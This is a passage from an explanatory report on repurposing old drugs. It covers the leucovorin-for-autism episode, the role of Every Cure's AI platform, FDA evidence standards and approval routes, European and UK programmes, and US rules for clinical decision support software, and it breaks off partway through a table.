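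Supporters of waiting can point to some very large mistakes. Kadiyala and colleagues recall that doctors prescribed menopausal hormones to prevent heart disease because of observational studies, until a randomised trial showed more heart disease and breast cancer in the women who took them. Low-dose aspirin seemed an even safer choice for healthy older people, but in the ASPREE trial it increased major bleeding without a net benefit. Defenders of early access can fairly answer that these were mostly healthy people taking a drug for years. Their situation was much like that of a patient with mild disease, but the examples are of little help in deciding how to treat someone with three months to live.

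Early prescribing can also prevent the trial that would show whether a treatment works. By August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans had received plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients through a national access programme with no control group. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died. This objection is much weaker for a disease with a few dozen patients worldwide, where no large trial is possible. For common diseases, RECOVERY suggests a better compromise, making a simple trial the normal way to get an unproven drug.

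### Liability and insurance

Prescribing off-label is not negligent in itself. In a malpractice case, a US court generally asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable doctor in that field would have done. Coverys, a malpractice insurer, notes that off-label treatment is sometimes the standard of care and that withholding it may be a disservice to the patient. But a new AI suggestion has no established practice or guideline to support it. The software's recommendation is unlikely to be enough of a defense, so the doctor's best protection is probably a written record of the papers read, the options tried, the patient's consent and the stopping date.

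Insurance is often the bigger obstacle. Snow and Richardson (2026), in *Old Drugs, New Tricks*, call it the most obvious barrier to off-label use. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Off-Label Drug Use in Cancer Treatment*, Medicare and many private insurers pay for off-label cancer drugs if an approved compendium (a reference work compiled by experts) lists the use. A newly suggested use won't be listed. In slides for the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting, an FDA official warned that compendia may cite little current evidence, so a listing doesn't guarantee that the evidence is good.

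If an insurer refuses to cover the drug, the doctor can appeal with supporting studies, but the appeal is unlikely to succeed if none were done in patients. If the drug is a cheap generic, the patient may pay for it instead. In 2019, insurers paid an average of $10.66 for an off-label trazodone prescription, and a third of such prescriptions went to uninsured or self-paying patients. The blood tests and scans needed to use a drug safely can cost far more than the tablets, so patients should ask about those bills too before they start.

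## Leucovorin for autism, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 thousands of American parents asked doctors to prescribe leucovorin for their autistic children, although no large trial had tested it for autism. Leucovorin, also called folinic acid, is a cheap prescription form of folate (vitamin B9). Doctors mainly use it to protect patients from the toxic effects of methotrexate, a drug for cancer and autoimmune disease. Between February and September, Every Cure, a television report and the US government promoted leucovorin for autism.

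### The mechanism and the early trials

The idea began with Vincent Ramaekers, a doctor who found that some children with developmental disorders had normal folate in their blood but little in their spinal fluid, a condition called cerebral folate deficiency. Ramaekers and Edward Quadros then proposed a cause, as the CBS News report *Parents say son with autism was nonverbal until trying an off-label drug* explains. In some children, antibodies might block folate receptor alpha, the protein that normally carries folate into the brain. Leucovorin can enter the brain through a second, less efficient carrier.

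For this to explain autism, many autistic children must have the antibodies, the antibodies must lower folate in the brain, and that deficiency must impair speech. Every Cure estimates that 50% to 70% of autistic people have the antibodies. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation estimated that only 7% to 30% have the deficiency, depending on how doctors measure folate (Scientific American's *Trump Team Backs Unproven Autism Drug, Sparking Scientific Concern*). If both estimates are right, at least four in ten autistic people with the antibodies don't have the deficiency. Goldman and Chabner (2026), in *Cerebral Folate Deficiency, Autism, and the Role of Leucovorin*, concluded that evidence for the blocking mechanism is lacking.

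The best-known trial, published in 2018, gave leucovorin or a placebo to 48 autistic children with language problems for 12 weeks. Those on the drug gained 5.7 more points on a standard measure of verbal communication (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.4), so the true benefit could be substantial or hardly noticeable. Small trials in France, India and China also reported improvements, though they didn't all measure the same symptoms. Every Cure puts response rates at 44% to 56% with leucovorin and 14% to 20% with placebo.

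According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, most of the studies came from one group of researchers, and all had fewer than 100 patients. Richard Frye, the neurologist who led the 2018 trial, is the drug's most prominent advocate. He self-published a book on folate and autism and consults for a company that sells a high-folate supplement (The Transmitter's *Who is Richard Frye, the neurologist who researches and advocates*). Independent trials are more important as a result, though none of this makes the results wrong.

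Suppose one in ten ideas like this is right, and a trial comes out positive for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A positive result would then raise the chance that the drug works from 10% to 64%. If flaws in the design push the false-positive rate to 30%, the chance rises only to 23%.

### What Every Cure's AI platform did

Every Cure publicised leucovorin for autism, but as far as the public record shows, its AI platform did not find the idea. The 2018 trial appeared four years before the nonprofit launched. CBS News says Every Cure "brought to light" the existing work of Frye, Ramaekers, Quadros and others.

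Several articles hint at a larger role for the software, but none of them names the drug. *Elsevier and Every Cure treating rare diseases with generic drugs at scale* reports that autism was on the first list of ten diseases that Every Cure gave the publisher Elsevier for an algorithmic search. *Every Cure and BioPhy Partner to Repurpose Existing Drugs Faster with AI* (Pennic, 2024) reports that an AI pilot identified potential treatments for several diseases, including autism. AARP also reports that the platform flagged possible autism treatments.

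In July 2025, Every Cure's web page on leucovorin called the treatment "a powerful example of data-driven drug repurposing" and mentioned the AI platform in the next sentence, but gave no score or rank. In its annual report, Every Cure lists folinic acid for cerebral folate deficiency as an active programme. It says programmes begin with "AI predictions or expert-sourced ideas", but does not say which led to this one.

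The platform scores every drug against every disease, so it has presumably scored leucovorin for autism too. A high score would be weak evidence of a discovery, because researchers had already published trials of the treatment. The case shows neither an AI error nor an AI discovery. But CBS News described Every Cure's AI in one sentence and leucovorin in the next, so a reader could easily conclude that the software had found the treatment.

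### One boy on television

CBS broadcast *Parents say off-label drug helped son with autism speak* (2025) on 17 February. Mason Connor had been diagnosed with autism at two and a half and did not talk. His parents said he spoke his first words three days after starting leucovorin at age three.

Many autistic children who speak late do so without the drug. In a 2013 study by Ericka Wodka and colleagues, 70% of 535 autistic children with severe language delay at age four later learned to speak in phrases. The three-day gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because reporters choose striking cases. If 1,000 such children started a useless drug, and one in 200 would have said a first word in any given three days anyway, five families would have a story like the Connors'.

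Eight days after the broadcast, a spokesman for the charity Autism Speaks asked for larger controlled trials, according to the charity's *FOX News interviews Andy Shih on the drug leucovorin* (2025). In March, Every Cure asked its supporters to tell others about "leucovorin for autism spectrum disorder", which it listed among the treatments it was helping to advance.

Every Cure worded much of its July page carefully. It wrote that leucovorin "may help" some people, that it isn't a cure, and that nobody had studied its long-term use in autism. Under GRADE, "may" fits evidence from a few small, imperfect trials. But Every Cure also advised that "everyone with ASD could consider having" a blood test for the antibodies. The FDA hasn't cleared or approved any such test, and the American Academy of Pediatrics warns that the available ones aren't standardised.

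Every Cure also told families that children who tested negative might still benefit, and that it might be worth asking a doctor about the drug even without a test. If leucovorin remains an option whatever the result, the test does little to help families decide whether to use it. The page was also inconsistent about side effects. It quoted the president of a supportive foundation saying that no parent had reported any, but its FAQ listed rates of 11.7% for excitement or agitation and 9.5% for aggression.

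### The White House event and the FDA's 46 patients

At a White House event on 22 September 2025, President Trump and senior health officials linked paracetamol in pregnancy to autism. FDA commissioner Marty Makary also announced a label change for leucovorin "so that it can be available to children with autism" (quoted in BioSpace's *What the leucovorin approval signals or doesn't about the FDA's rare disease*). He said that "hundreds of thousands of kids" could benefit, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves leucovorin for ultrarare cerebral folate deficiency subset without clinical trial*.

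The FDA's written announcement that day was much narrower. The agency said it had begun the approval of leucovorin for cerebral folate deficiency, after analysing literature from 2009 to 2024. According to TribLive, even Frye was "kinda surprised" that the agency was acting without more studies.

López Lloreda obtained the agency's list of publications for *The 23 studies the FDA based its expanded leucovorin label on* (2025). The publications described a total of 46 people, mostly toddlers, whose folate deficiency came from variants in FOLR1, the gene for the folate receptor. An FDA official said that 85% of them had improved. This is fairly good evidence for treating the genetic condition with leucovorin, because the variants explain the deficiency and treatment returned folate in the spinal fluid to normal. But it provides very little evidence about autistic children without these variants,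 whose receptor gene works.

According to the AP, the FDA estimates that the genetic condition affects fewer than one in a million Americans, which would be fewer than about 340 people. George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, told López Lloreda that the agency had looked at the antibody theory, but the evidence wasn't "sufficiently compelling" to include the many more patients whom the theory would cover. Tidmarsh, who did not mention AI, said the drug had reached the agency through an official at the National Institutes of Health, who had met experts and autistic people and drawn up a list of about a dozen drugs that doctors already prescribed off-label.

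About 80,000 people joined a Facebook group where many parents looked for a doctor willing to prescribe leucovorin, according to Michigan Public's *As parents clamor for a treatment touted for autism, doctors hesitate* (2026). Facebook deleted the group in late October for breaking its rules.

### The retraction and the approval

On 29 January 2026 the *European Journal of Pediatrics* retracted the Indian trial, the largest placebo-controlled one. Its authors had reported that, among 77 children, symptoms improved in those who took folinic acid for 24 weeks. After readers raised concerns, the journal commissioned a statistical review, which could not reproduce the results from the authors' dataset (Disability Scoop's *Autism Study Of Drug Touted By Trump Administration Retracted*). The journal said the authors could submit a corrected version for full peer review.

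Every Cure marked the Indian trial as retracted on its web page, which it last updated in March 2026 under a new title, *Calcium Folinate may help with improving verbal communication in certain individuals*. But it kept the response rates of 44% to 56%, which the earlier version had drawn from three trials, including the retracted one. The new version was about cerebral folate deficiency instead of autism, yet it still relied on trials in autistic children. A reviewer should notice when the named disease changes without new evidence. Every Cure has since said the drug is no longer one of its active programmes.

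The FDA approved leucovorin on 10 March 2026 for adults and children with cerebral folate deficiency and a FOLR1 variant, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA Widens Approval Of Drug Hyped For Autism* (2026). The agency relied on the published cases and did not require a new trial. It did not approve the drug for autism, and the American Academy of Pediatrics reports that the agency considered the evidence for that use insufficient.

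### How much prescribing rose

Three studies in major journals measured the surge, and their headline figures range from 46% to more than 2,000%.

| Journal | Who and what it counted | Comparison | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA Network Open* | Prescriptions per 100,000 outpatient visits by 838,801 children with autism | The 2023–2024 average with November 2025 | 34 to 835 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | Children aged 0 to 17 who filled a prescription, from nearly all US retail pharmacies | The week before the White House event with the week of the event | 4.6 to 6.7 per 100,000 children (46%) |
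| *The Lancet* | Prescriptions to children | The period after the event with normal levels | 71% |

The *JAMA Network Open* figure is the largest partly because the researchers counted only autistic children and started from years when very few took the drug. They used health records from January 2023 to January 2026, covering 11.9 million visits. According to UC San Diego's *Leucovorin Prescriptions for Children with Autism Surged After Public Attention*, the team couldn't always tell why a doctor had prescribed the drug. The rate had reached 335 by August 2025, nearly ten times its starting level, before anyone promoted leucovorin at the White House.

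The 46% rise in the *New England Journal* study covers a single week, after most of that early growth had occurred. During 2025, the number of children who filled a prescription each week rose about eightfold, from 734 to 5,858, according to the University of Michigan's *More leucovorin prescribed to kids after federal officials touted its unproven benefits*. The US has about 73 million children, so the pre-event rate of 4.6 per 100,000 is roughly 3,400 children a week. About half of the year's rise therefore came before the event.

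The *Lancet* figure of 71%, which Scientific American's *FDA declines to approve drug touted by Trump as a treatment* also reports, compares prescriptions after the event with the level the researchers considered normal. The rise would have been far larger compared with the 2024 level, so their baseline probably included most of the earlier growth. Gounder, who reported the Connors' story for CBS, writes that the study suggests stories like Mason's may help explain the rise.

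These studies measured the timing of the surge, which can't prove its cause. In the *New England Journal* study, prescriptions to adults served as a useful negative control. They didn't jump after the event, so a general change in supply or pharmacy records is an unlikely explanation. The influences of early 2025 are harder to separate. UC San Diego points to a television segment about one family, while Gizmodo's *Trump and RFK Jr. boosted this unproven autism drug. Some parents listened* credits a Fox News report about several families. Every Cure was promoting the drug in the same months, and nobody has measured its share of the effect.

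Some researchers suspect that the extra demand contributed to shortages of leucovorin for cancer patients who depend on it. The University of Michigan presents this as speculation.

### The case for prescribing it and the case against

Supporters have a reasonable argument. Leucovorin is cheap, doctors have used it for decades, and the results of published trials are mostly consistent. Frye told CBS that companies have no reason to pay for a large trial of an inexpensive generic. Parents worry that their children will lose years of possible progress waiting for one. Frye's claims are more modest than some of the publicity. "This isn't a panacea, this isn't the autism pill," Frye told Michigan Public (2026).

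The American Academy of Pediatrics considers the evidence insufficient to support prescribing leucovorin for autism unless the child also has cerebral folate deficiency. It advises doctors to explain the evidence to families who ask for the drug, decide with them, and refer children with a suspected deficiency to a specialist. Nobody knows the best dose, how long treatment should last or the risks of taking high doses for years. The drug can also hide the blood signs of vitamin B12 deficiency while nerve damage continues, and in one rare genetic disorder it can make symptoms worse.

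On routine prescribing, the Academy has the stronger case, because a few months' delay is unlikely to be fatal in autism. The supporters' point about funding is still a good argument for public money. If leucovorin raises the response rate from 17% to 50%, as the early trials suggest, a new trial would need only about 60 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a smaller increase, to 30%, it would need about 330. Pharmacies dispensed the drug to 47,394 American children in 2025, for all uses.

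### Which checks would have caught the problems

Most of the weaknesses were visible before the surge, but one wasn't.

| Problem | Check that exposes it | When somebody could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials were small and mostly from one group | Tracing each paper to its patients and authors | Before the CBS broadcast of 17 February 2025 |
| Nobody had shown that the antibodies cause the folate shortage in autistic children | Testing each step of the mechanism | Before the broadcast |
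| One boy's first words seemed to show that the drug works | Asking how often this would happen anyway | On the day of the broadcast |
| Every Cure suggested an unvalidated test to everyone with autism | Having a specialist review the wording | Before the advice went online |
| The FDA's evidence concerned a different condition | Matching the patients in the papers to the patients in the claim | In part on 22 September 2025, and fully on 2 October, when López Lloreda described the studies |
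| The Indian trial's results did not match its data | Reanalysing the data, or searching for a retraction | By search, only from 29 January 2026 |

A doctor who looked up the Indian trial in December 2025 would have found no retraction. The retraction was visible by February 2026, but many children were already taking the drug by then. Doctors who prescribe a drug based on a few papers should therefore set retraction alerts for those papers and tell the family if one is retracted.

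Checking the references would not have been enough to reject leucovorin in early 2025, because the papers existed, described randomised trials in autistic children, and reported what supporters claimed. A careful reviewer would have rated the evidence as low-certainty and recommended a larger trial. That conclusion still holds, because the retraction removed evidence that the drug works but did not show that it is ineffective.

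## Getting a new use approved

The FDA approved leucovorin for a rare genetic condition but not for autism. US law requires "substantial evidence of effectiveness" for both uses.

### The legal standard of proof

The FDA's *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026), a notice asking the public for ideas, describes substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The results must allow such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the effect its label claims. One such study can be enough if the FDA also finds convincing "confirmatory evidence", such as proof of how the drug works.

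The FDA has traditionally asked for two trials, and a calculation for AI-suggested drugs shows why one may not be enough. Suppose a trial comes out positive for 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 32. If a suggestion starts with a 7.4% chance of being right, one positive trial raises that to 72%, so more than a quarter of the drugs that pass one trial still wouldn't work. A second positive trial raises the chance to 99%. Good confirmatory evidence can partly replace the second trial.

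FDA rules allow a "well-controlled" study to compare patients with the known course of their disease instead of with a placebo group, if that course is predictable enough. Emily Freilich, who heads the FDA's neurology division, explained the leucovorin decision at a public meeting in August 2026 (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Drug Repurposing*, 2026, afternoon transcript). The genetic condition is progressive and fatal without treatment, but patients on leucovorin were living long lives. Autism has no such predictable course, so only a trial with a control group can show whether leucovorin helps.

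Health records can also count as evidence for approval. Marie Bradley, an FDA adviser, told the meeting that the agency had approved the transplant drug Prograf for lung transplants based on an observational study. Such a study needs suitable data, a design that can answer the question, and conduct that meets regulatory requirements. The Alzheimer's study of metformin would fail the design requirement because its comparison group was flawed.

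### What a published paper must contain

The evidence for an old drug may consist entirely of papers that other people wrote years ago. Most of the FDA's experience in judging such papers comes from Project Renewal, which updates the labels of old cancer drugs. The agency's slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting list the questions its reviewers ask, and earlier suggestions show why each one matters.

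| FDA's question | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Who conducted the study? | One group of researchers ran most of the leucovorin studies in autism |
| How detailed is the report? | Case reports of leucovorin didn't always state which formulation patients took |
| How objective are the outcomes? | Hope can influence a parent's rating of a child's speech, but not a count of deaths |
| Did the researchers specify the analysis in advance? | COV-BARRIER missed its planned main goal, although fewer patients on baricitinib died |
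| Is the result clinically meaningful and statistically persuasive? | Fish oil helped 5 of 11 people with primary Raynaud's and olive oil 1 of 9, which could be chance |
| Do the trial's other outcomes agree? | Indomethacin looked good on a combined score but not on any single test |
| Do other studies agree? | Two trials of magnesium for migraine in 1996 conflicted |

The final question is whether the paper gives enough detail to count as an adequate and well-controlled trial. An abstract almost never will.

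Even if a paper is convincing, Freilich said, reviewers may still have to establish the right dose for the new use and whether patients can tolerate it, since they may be more vulnerable than those who already take the drug. Reviewers must also show that the product on sale behaves in the body like the one in the studies. For leucovorin, FDA staff did much of this work themselves.

The FDA doesn't count treatment guidelines or compendia as evidence, according to one of its slides. Sundeep Agrawal, who works on Project Renewal, said that compendia can be unclear about how their editors judged a use, and that different compendia may cite different studies for the same use. FDA reviewers use them to find the original trials, then read those.

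### The US routes and who can use them

| Route | Who starts it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental application | The company that holds the drug's approval | The company has to want the new use |
| 505(b)(2) application | Any company | It has to submit a full application, though it can rely partly on other people's studies |
| MODERN Labeling Act | The FDA | The original brand's approval must have been withdrawn, with no patents or exclusivity left |
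| Literature review and Federal Register notice | The FDA | A company still has to apply |

A company files a supplemental application with the FDA to add a use to a drug's existing label. This is the normal route for a drug that still earns money, and Eli Lilly used it for baricitinib.

A 505(b)(2) application, named after a section of the drug law, lets a company rely on published studies or on the FDA's earlier findings about a drug. In 2023 the FDA approved Lodoco, a low dose of the old gout drug colchicine, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Academic researchers had run the main trial, in 5,522 patients with heart disease. Over about two and a half years, 6.8% of those on colchicine had a heart attack, a stroke or another event the trial counted, compared with 9.6% of those on placebo. Lodoco is a 0.5 mg tablet, while generic colchicine comes as 0.6 mg, so a pharmacist can't simply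 substitute the generic.

The MODERN Labeling Act, which Congress passed in 2020, allows the FDA to order changes to generic labels without waiting for an application. The update must benefit public health, and there must be new evidence, outdated content or formatting, or a use that doctors accept but the label omits. The FDA notifies the generic manufacturers and considers any objections before it decides, and a new use still needs substantial evidence.

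The FDA first used this power in June 2026, on the acne drug isotretinoin. The changes listed in the agency's bulletin concern format and safety warnings, not a new use. The agency had issued a second order by August.

In the last route, FDA staff review the literature and publish a notice inviting companies to apply. The agency did this in 2001 for two antibiotics, doxycycline and penicillin G procaine, against inhaled anthrax, and later for two treatments for radiation exposure. The government had its own interest in these emergency drugs. A separate law gives companies extra market exclusivity for doing studies in children that the FDA has requested, but that exclusivity is worth little once generics are on sale.

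Project Renewal combines a literature review with a supplemental application. An outside partner searches the compendia, practising oncologists discuss how they use the drug, and the FDA reviews the evidence and sends the company a package to submit. According to Citeline's *Project Renewal*, the agency targeted 40 old chemotherapy drugs. By May 2026 it had updated three: capecitabine, temozolomide and fludarabine.

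Cancer is probably the easiest field for this approach, because large publicly funded trials have measured survival for decades. Agrawal asked whether approvals based on old papers might set a precedent for new drugs. If a company could cite such an approval to justify weaker evidence for an expensive new product, the programme would do harm well beyond old drugs.

### Why old drugs often have no applicant

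Over 80% of approved drugs are generic, according to David Fajgenbaum of Every Cure. FDA (2025) explains that a generic drug's label must match the original brand's label, with limited exceptions. A generic manufacturer therefore can't just add a new use, and if the brand's owner has left the market, there may be no one keeping the original label up to date. To update leucovorin's label, the FDA had to revive an approval that had lapsed in the 1990s.

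Companies also have little financial reason to seek approval for a new use of a generic drug. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and leads 50,000 more patients to take a generic that earns its makers $20 per patient each year. That is $1 million a year, and if ten companies share it equally, the one that paid for the trial would need 200 years to recover the cost. A company that runs a new trial can get three years of exclusivity for the new use, but doctors can still prescribe the cheaper generics off-label.

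Janet Woodcock, a former acting FDA commissioner, described further obstacles in the morning session of the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing* (2026). Generic companies don't want to add new uses to their labels because doing so brings extra safety monitoring. Outside groups may have good evidence but nowhere to send it, since they can't submit it to a generic company's application. FDA reviewers also have legal deadlines for other work. These obstacles are real, though Woodcock now sits on Every Cure's board and so has an interest in easier routes to approval.

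She suggested that the FDA could publish a finding that a use is safe and effective, without changing any label. This would avoid arguments with ten generic manufacturers, and few doctors read the label of an old drug. Susan Cantrell, who leads an association of managed care pharmacists, said that insurers can refuse to cover a use that is on the label and can cover one that isn't.

The label still matters for some patients. Emily Einstein of the American Society of Addiction Medicine said that some prisons and jails don't allow off-label prescribing, although many of the people they hold have addictions. Family doctors may also hesitate to prescribe a drug off-label even when specialists do so routinely. A published finding would help these patients only if prisons and doctors agreed to treat it like a label.

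### The FDA's 2026 framework

In May 2026 the FDA asked for ideas about approved drugs for which no company seems to want a new use. A candidate should meet three criteria:

- Compelling scientific evidence supports the drug's effectiveness for the new use.
- The dosage form and the way patients take the drug are the same as for an approved use.
- The drug's safety is comparable in the new patients and the existing ones.

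Many AI suggestions fail before anyone examines the evidence for them. Ripasudil, which the AI system Robin suggested for macular degeneration, isn't approved in the United States, and the eye drop might need a new formulation to treat the retina.

The agency also accepted ideas that don't yet meet all the criteria, and sorted them into three scenarios by their evidence.

| Scenario | Evidence so far | What has to happen next |
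|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough may already exist to show safety and effectiveness | FDA review, with no new trial |
| 2 | Case reports or small pilot studies | Larger, well-controlled studies |
| 3 | Laboratory tests, AI predictions or other preclinical data, with no clinical evidence | Everything, starting with a first study in patients |

AI predictions fall into the weakest group, and the FDA also classes them as preclinical data in its press release. The categories depend on the evidence rather than on where the idea came from, so an AI suggestion can start in scenario 1 if the software has found good trials that people overlooked. A developer who wants the FDA's attention should therefore submit the trials and mention the software's score only briefly.

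### What the public asked for

The FDA received 608 comments. Its staff removed near-duplicates that shared at least 95% of their text, which left 547. Of these, 420 recommended at least one drug, and together they named 132 distinct drug–disease pairs. The staff used a government version of ChatGPT to help sort the comments and checked its work by hand, particularly for long attachments, where pairs are hard to count. The figures are preliminary.

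Organised campaigns had a large effect on the totals. Ketamine, an old anaesthetic, appeared in 223 of the 547 comments, or 41%. Ember Health, which offers ketamine infusions, had encouraged patients and clinicians to write in. The comments proposed about 16 uses for the drug, or roughly 12% of the distinct pairs. Removing near-duplicates doesn't correct for the campaigns, because a campaign letter with a personal paragraph added can easily fall below 95% similarity.

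The Reagan-Udall Foundation slides show a different pattern for long COVID, which 139 comments mentioned. Some of these comments also used campaign wording, but the main requests were for investment and research. The comments included recommendations for 23 treatments, and the most popular, the addiction drug naltrexone, got only eight.

The number of comments gives some indication of demand. Mental health drew the most comments of any disease area, although the FDA had left it off its proposed priorities, as Snow and Richardson noted in May. But rare diseases will rank low in such a count because few people have any one of them. The 93 comments on rare diseases named 82 different diseases. The largest group, 23 comments on a chronic pain condition, came mostly from people asking for ketamine.

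Caroline Huang, who presented the results for the FDA, said the number of comments won't decide whether a drug has enough evidence. Ketamine shows why each criterion needs its own check. Many trials have tested it for depression, and doctors could inject it, as they do for anaesthesia. But an anaesthetic patient usually has it once, with close monitoring, while someone with depression may have it repeatedly for months, so it could easily fail the third criterion.

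Industry and patient groups wanted any new framework to stay within existing law and not discourage investment, according to *Drug repurposing* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

### The agreement with Every Cure and later developments

The FDA has signed a research agreement with Every Cure to look for generic drugs that might treat rare diseases with no approved treatment. Mitra Ahadpour, an FDA official, told the August meeting that a high score from the MATRIX platform is "not a conclusion" and only shows where to look. The agreement doesn't lower the standard of proof. FDA staff could learn from it how often high scores lead to useful results, especially if they also record the failures.

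Ahadpour described her personal vision of building a system that updates itself as drugs lose their patents and new evidence appears, and that passes on only candidates the FDA has the power to act on. An automatic check of patents and brand withdrawals would save time even if the AI scores were poor, because those facts determine which route is open.

At the same meeting, the FDA promised to publish its full analysis of the comments and a framework for choosing candidates. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that the agency announced the new plan in October, and that one analyst thought it would leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

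Money for trials may do more than either plan. In *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund*, Kennedy and Klemin (2026) describe a $135 million fund from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. The fund, launched on 3 December, will focus on diseases that cause the most harm in low- and middle-income countries, and particularly on late-stage trials that can change treatment guidelines. The initial sum would pay for six or seven such trials at $20 million each, though simple trials of cheap drugs can cost much less.

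### What manufacturers may tell clinicians

A US company generally can't promote a drug for an unapproved use, even though doctors may prescribe it for that use. In January 2025 the FDA finalised guidance on what companies can tell clinicians about such uses. They may share journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbook material, and may add their own summary of an article if they include the article itself.

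The studies a company shares about an unapproved use should be scientifically sound. The company should state clearly that the FDA hasn't approved the use, and include the approved label, the studies' limitations and any contrary findings. It should keep this material separate from its advertising and avoid persuasive techniques such as celebrity endorsements. If the company follows the FDA's guidance, the agency doesn't intend to treat the communication alone as evidence that the company is marketing the drug for the new use.

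A published randomised trial could qualify, but a knowledge-graph score almost certainly wouldn't, because it isn't a study of what the drug does. The guidance also covers only communications to clinicians, not to patients.

The rules on promoting unapproved uses apply to companies responsible for a product's labelling and those who speak for them, not to most of the people who spread AI suggestions. Every Cure, a nonprofit that sells no drugs, could tell every family with an autistic child to consider leucovorin, while the drug's manufacturer would have to be far more careful even with doctors. An off-patent drug may have no company with a reason to publicise it, so much of what the public hears about it may come from groups that these rules don't cover.

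### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, as in the US, the company that holds a drug's authorisation normally applies to add a use. Donald Lo of REMEDi4ALL, an EU-funded project, told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that the scientific and regulatory obstacles are almost identical in both places. The main difference is that European health systems are much less likely to pay for a use that isn't on the label, so researchers have a stronger reason to seek approval.

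European regulators began a pilot in 2021 to help universities and charities repurpose medicines. Each project has a "champion", such as a research group or patient organisation, which gathers the evidence and gets scientific advice from regulators. The champion can't change the label itself, so it has to persuade a company to apply for the change.

REMEDi4ALL helps with that last step. Its 26 partner sites have worked with more than 300 projects, and Lo says most of the people behind them had never developed a drug. His team turns academic plans into trials that regulators would accept. Companies are often willing to apply for approval if public money pays for the evidence and they won't lose much. In August 2026 the project was hoping for its first new labelled use by the end of the year, so it is too early to judge the approach by its results. In December, REMEDi4ALL (2026) announced a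 catalogue of 59 policies that could support repurposing, including changes to funding and pricing.

The EU's revised pharmaceutical law could remove the need to persuade a company to seek approval for a new use. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, a nonprofit could send evidence for a new use directly to regulators if the use met an unmet medical need. If the regulators' opinion was favourable, companies selling the drug would have to update their labels. The proposal also offered four years of data protection for some new uses of old drugs. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the whole package in December 2025. Because a long transition period follows formal adoption, researchers still had to work under the old rules in December 2026.

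In Britain, a public body has already found a company to apply for a new use. NHS England set up its Medicines Repurposing Programme in 2021 with the drug regulator and other health agencies. Its best-known success is anastrozole, an off-patent breast cancer drug that can also prevent the disease. In a trial of 3,864 postmenopausal women at increased risk, 85 of those given anastrozole for five years developed breast cancer over about 11 years, compared with 165 of those given placebo. The programme worked with Accord Healthcare, a generic manufacturer, which applied for the new use. The regulator approved it in November 2023, and other manufacturers could then add the new use to their own labels.

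The anastrozole evidence came from a large randomised trial that was already complete, so the programme's achievement was administrative. An AI suggestion that had not been tested in a trial would need one before this kind of help could be useful.

### One suggestion from score to label

Every Cure's platform gave lenalidomide, a cancer drug related to thalidomide, a high score for Rosai–Dorfman disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells build up in the lymph nodes and other tissues. The drug's label still doesn't include this use. Doctors had published a case of a patient who took lenalidomide for the disease about ten years before the platform scored it, so the idea didn't necessarily originate with the software.

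| Stage | Evidence needed | Lenalidomide for Rosai–Dorfman disease |
|---|---|---|
| Score | None from patients | A high-scoring match |
| Expert review | Genuine, independent papers, and a dose that patients can tolerate | Every Cure adopted it as a programme |
| Clinical signal | Patients who improve more than they would have untreated | Doctors have treated patients off-label |
| Guideline | Enough evidence to convince a panel of specialists | A leading US cancer guideline lists it, with dexamethasone, as a preferred first treatment |
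| Substantial evidence | At least one adequate and well-controlled study, with confirmatory evidence | The FDA would have to judge the original studies |
| Application | A company willing to apply, or a route that the FDA can start | The brand's owner, or another company through 505(b)(2) |
| Label | An agreed dose, patient group and safety warnings | Not reached by August 2026 |

Fajgenbaum told the August meeting that Every Cure had worked with a doctor, Luke Chen, to get the guideline changed. The guideline is published by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres. Many US insurers follow the network's recommendations, so for most patients the guideline change may matter more than a change to the drug's label. Every Cure considers a treatment a success if patients benefit, whether or not the label changes. It had begun telling doctors and patients about lenalidomide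 two weeks before the meeting.

The guideline alone wouldn't justify FDA approval of lenalidomide for Rosai–Dorfman disease. The disease sometimes clears up without treatment, so a series of patients who improved on the drug is weaker evidence than the leucovorin cases were. A small randomised trial might be enough to measure the effect. If 20% of patients would improve without the drug and 60% with it, a trial of about 46 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers would also have to decide whether the drug's serious risks, including blood clots and severe birth defects, are acceptable for a disease that is often mild.

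The MODERN Act can't help while the original brand, Revlimid, is still on the market. Somebody would have to persuade its owner, Bristol Myers Squibb, to apply, or find another company willing to. Eli Lilly, by contrast, had a good reason to help pay for trials of baricitinib and submit the application. It still had exclusive rights to the drug, under licence from the company that discovered it, when BenevolentAI suggested it for COVID-19.

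## When the software itself is regulated

When the FDA approved baricitinib for COVID-19, it used trials to judge whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. It did not evaluate the software that BenevolentAI had used to find the drug. Whether the FDA regulates such software is a separate question that depends first on what the maker intends the program to do. Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can legally be a medical device, like a scanner or a pacemaker.

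When the FDA clears a program as a device, it isn't approving any of the drug uses the program suggests. The FDA may never have looked at a program that isn't a device.

### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients, from the device rules if it meets all four criteria below. The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full text.

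| Criterion | To stay outside device regulation, the software must | How a drug suggestion could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Not process medical images, signals or patterns | The program reads a patient's raw genetic data to pick a drug |
| 2. Information | Display or analyse medical information, such as patient records or peer-reviewed studies | The program relies on text-mined relations that nobody has verified |
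| 3. Recommendations | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | The program advises a patient, or tells the doctor what to prescribe |
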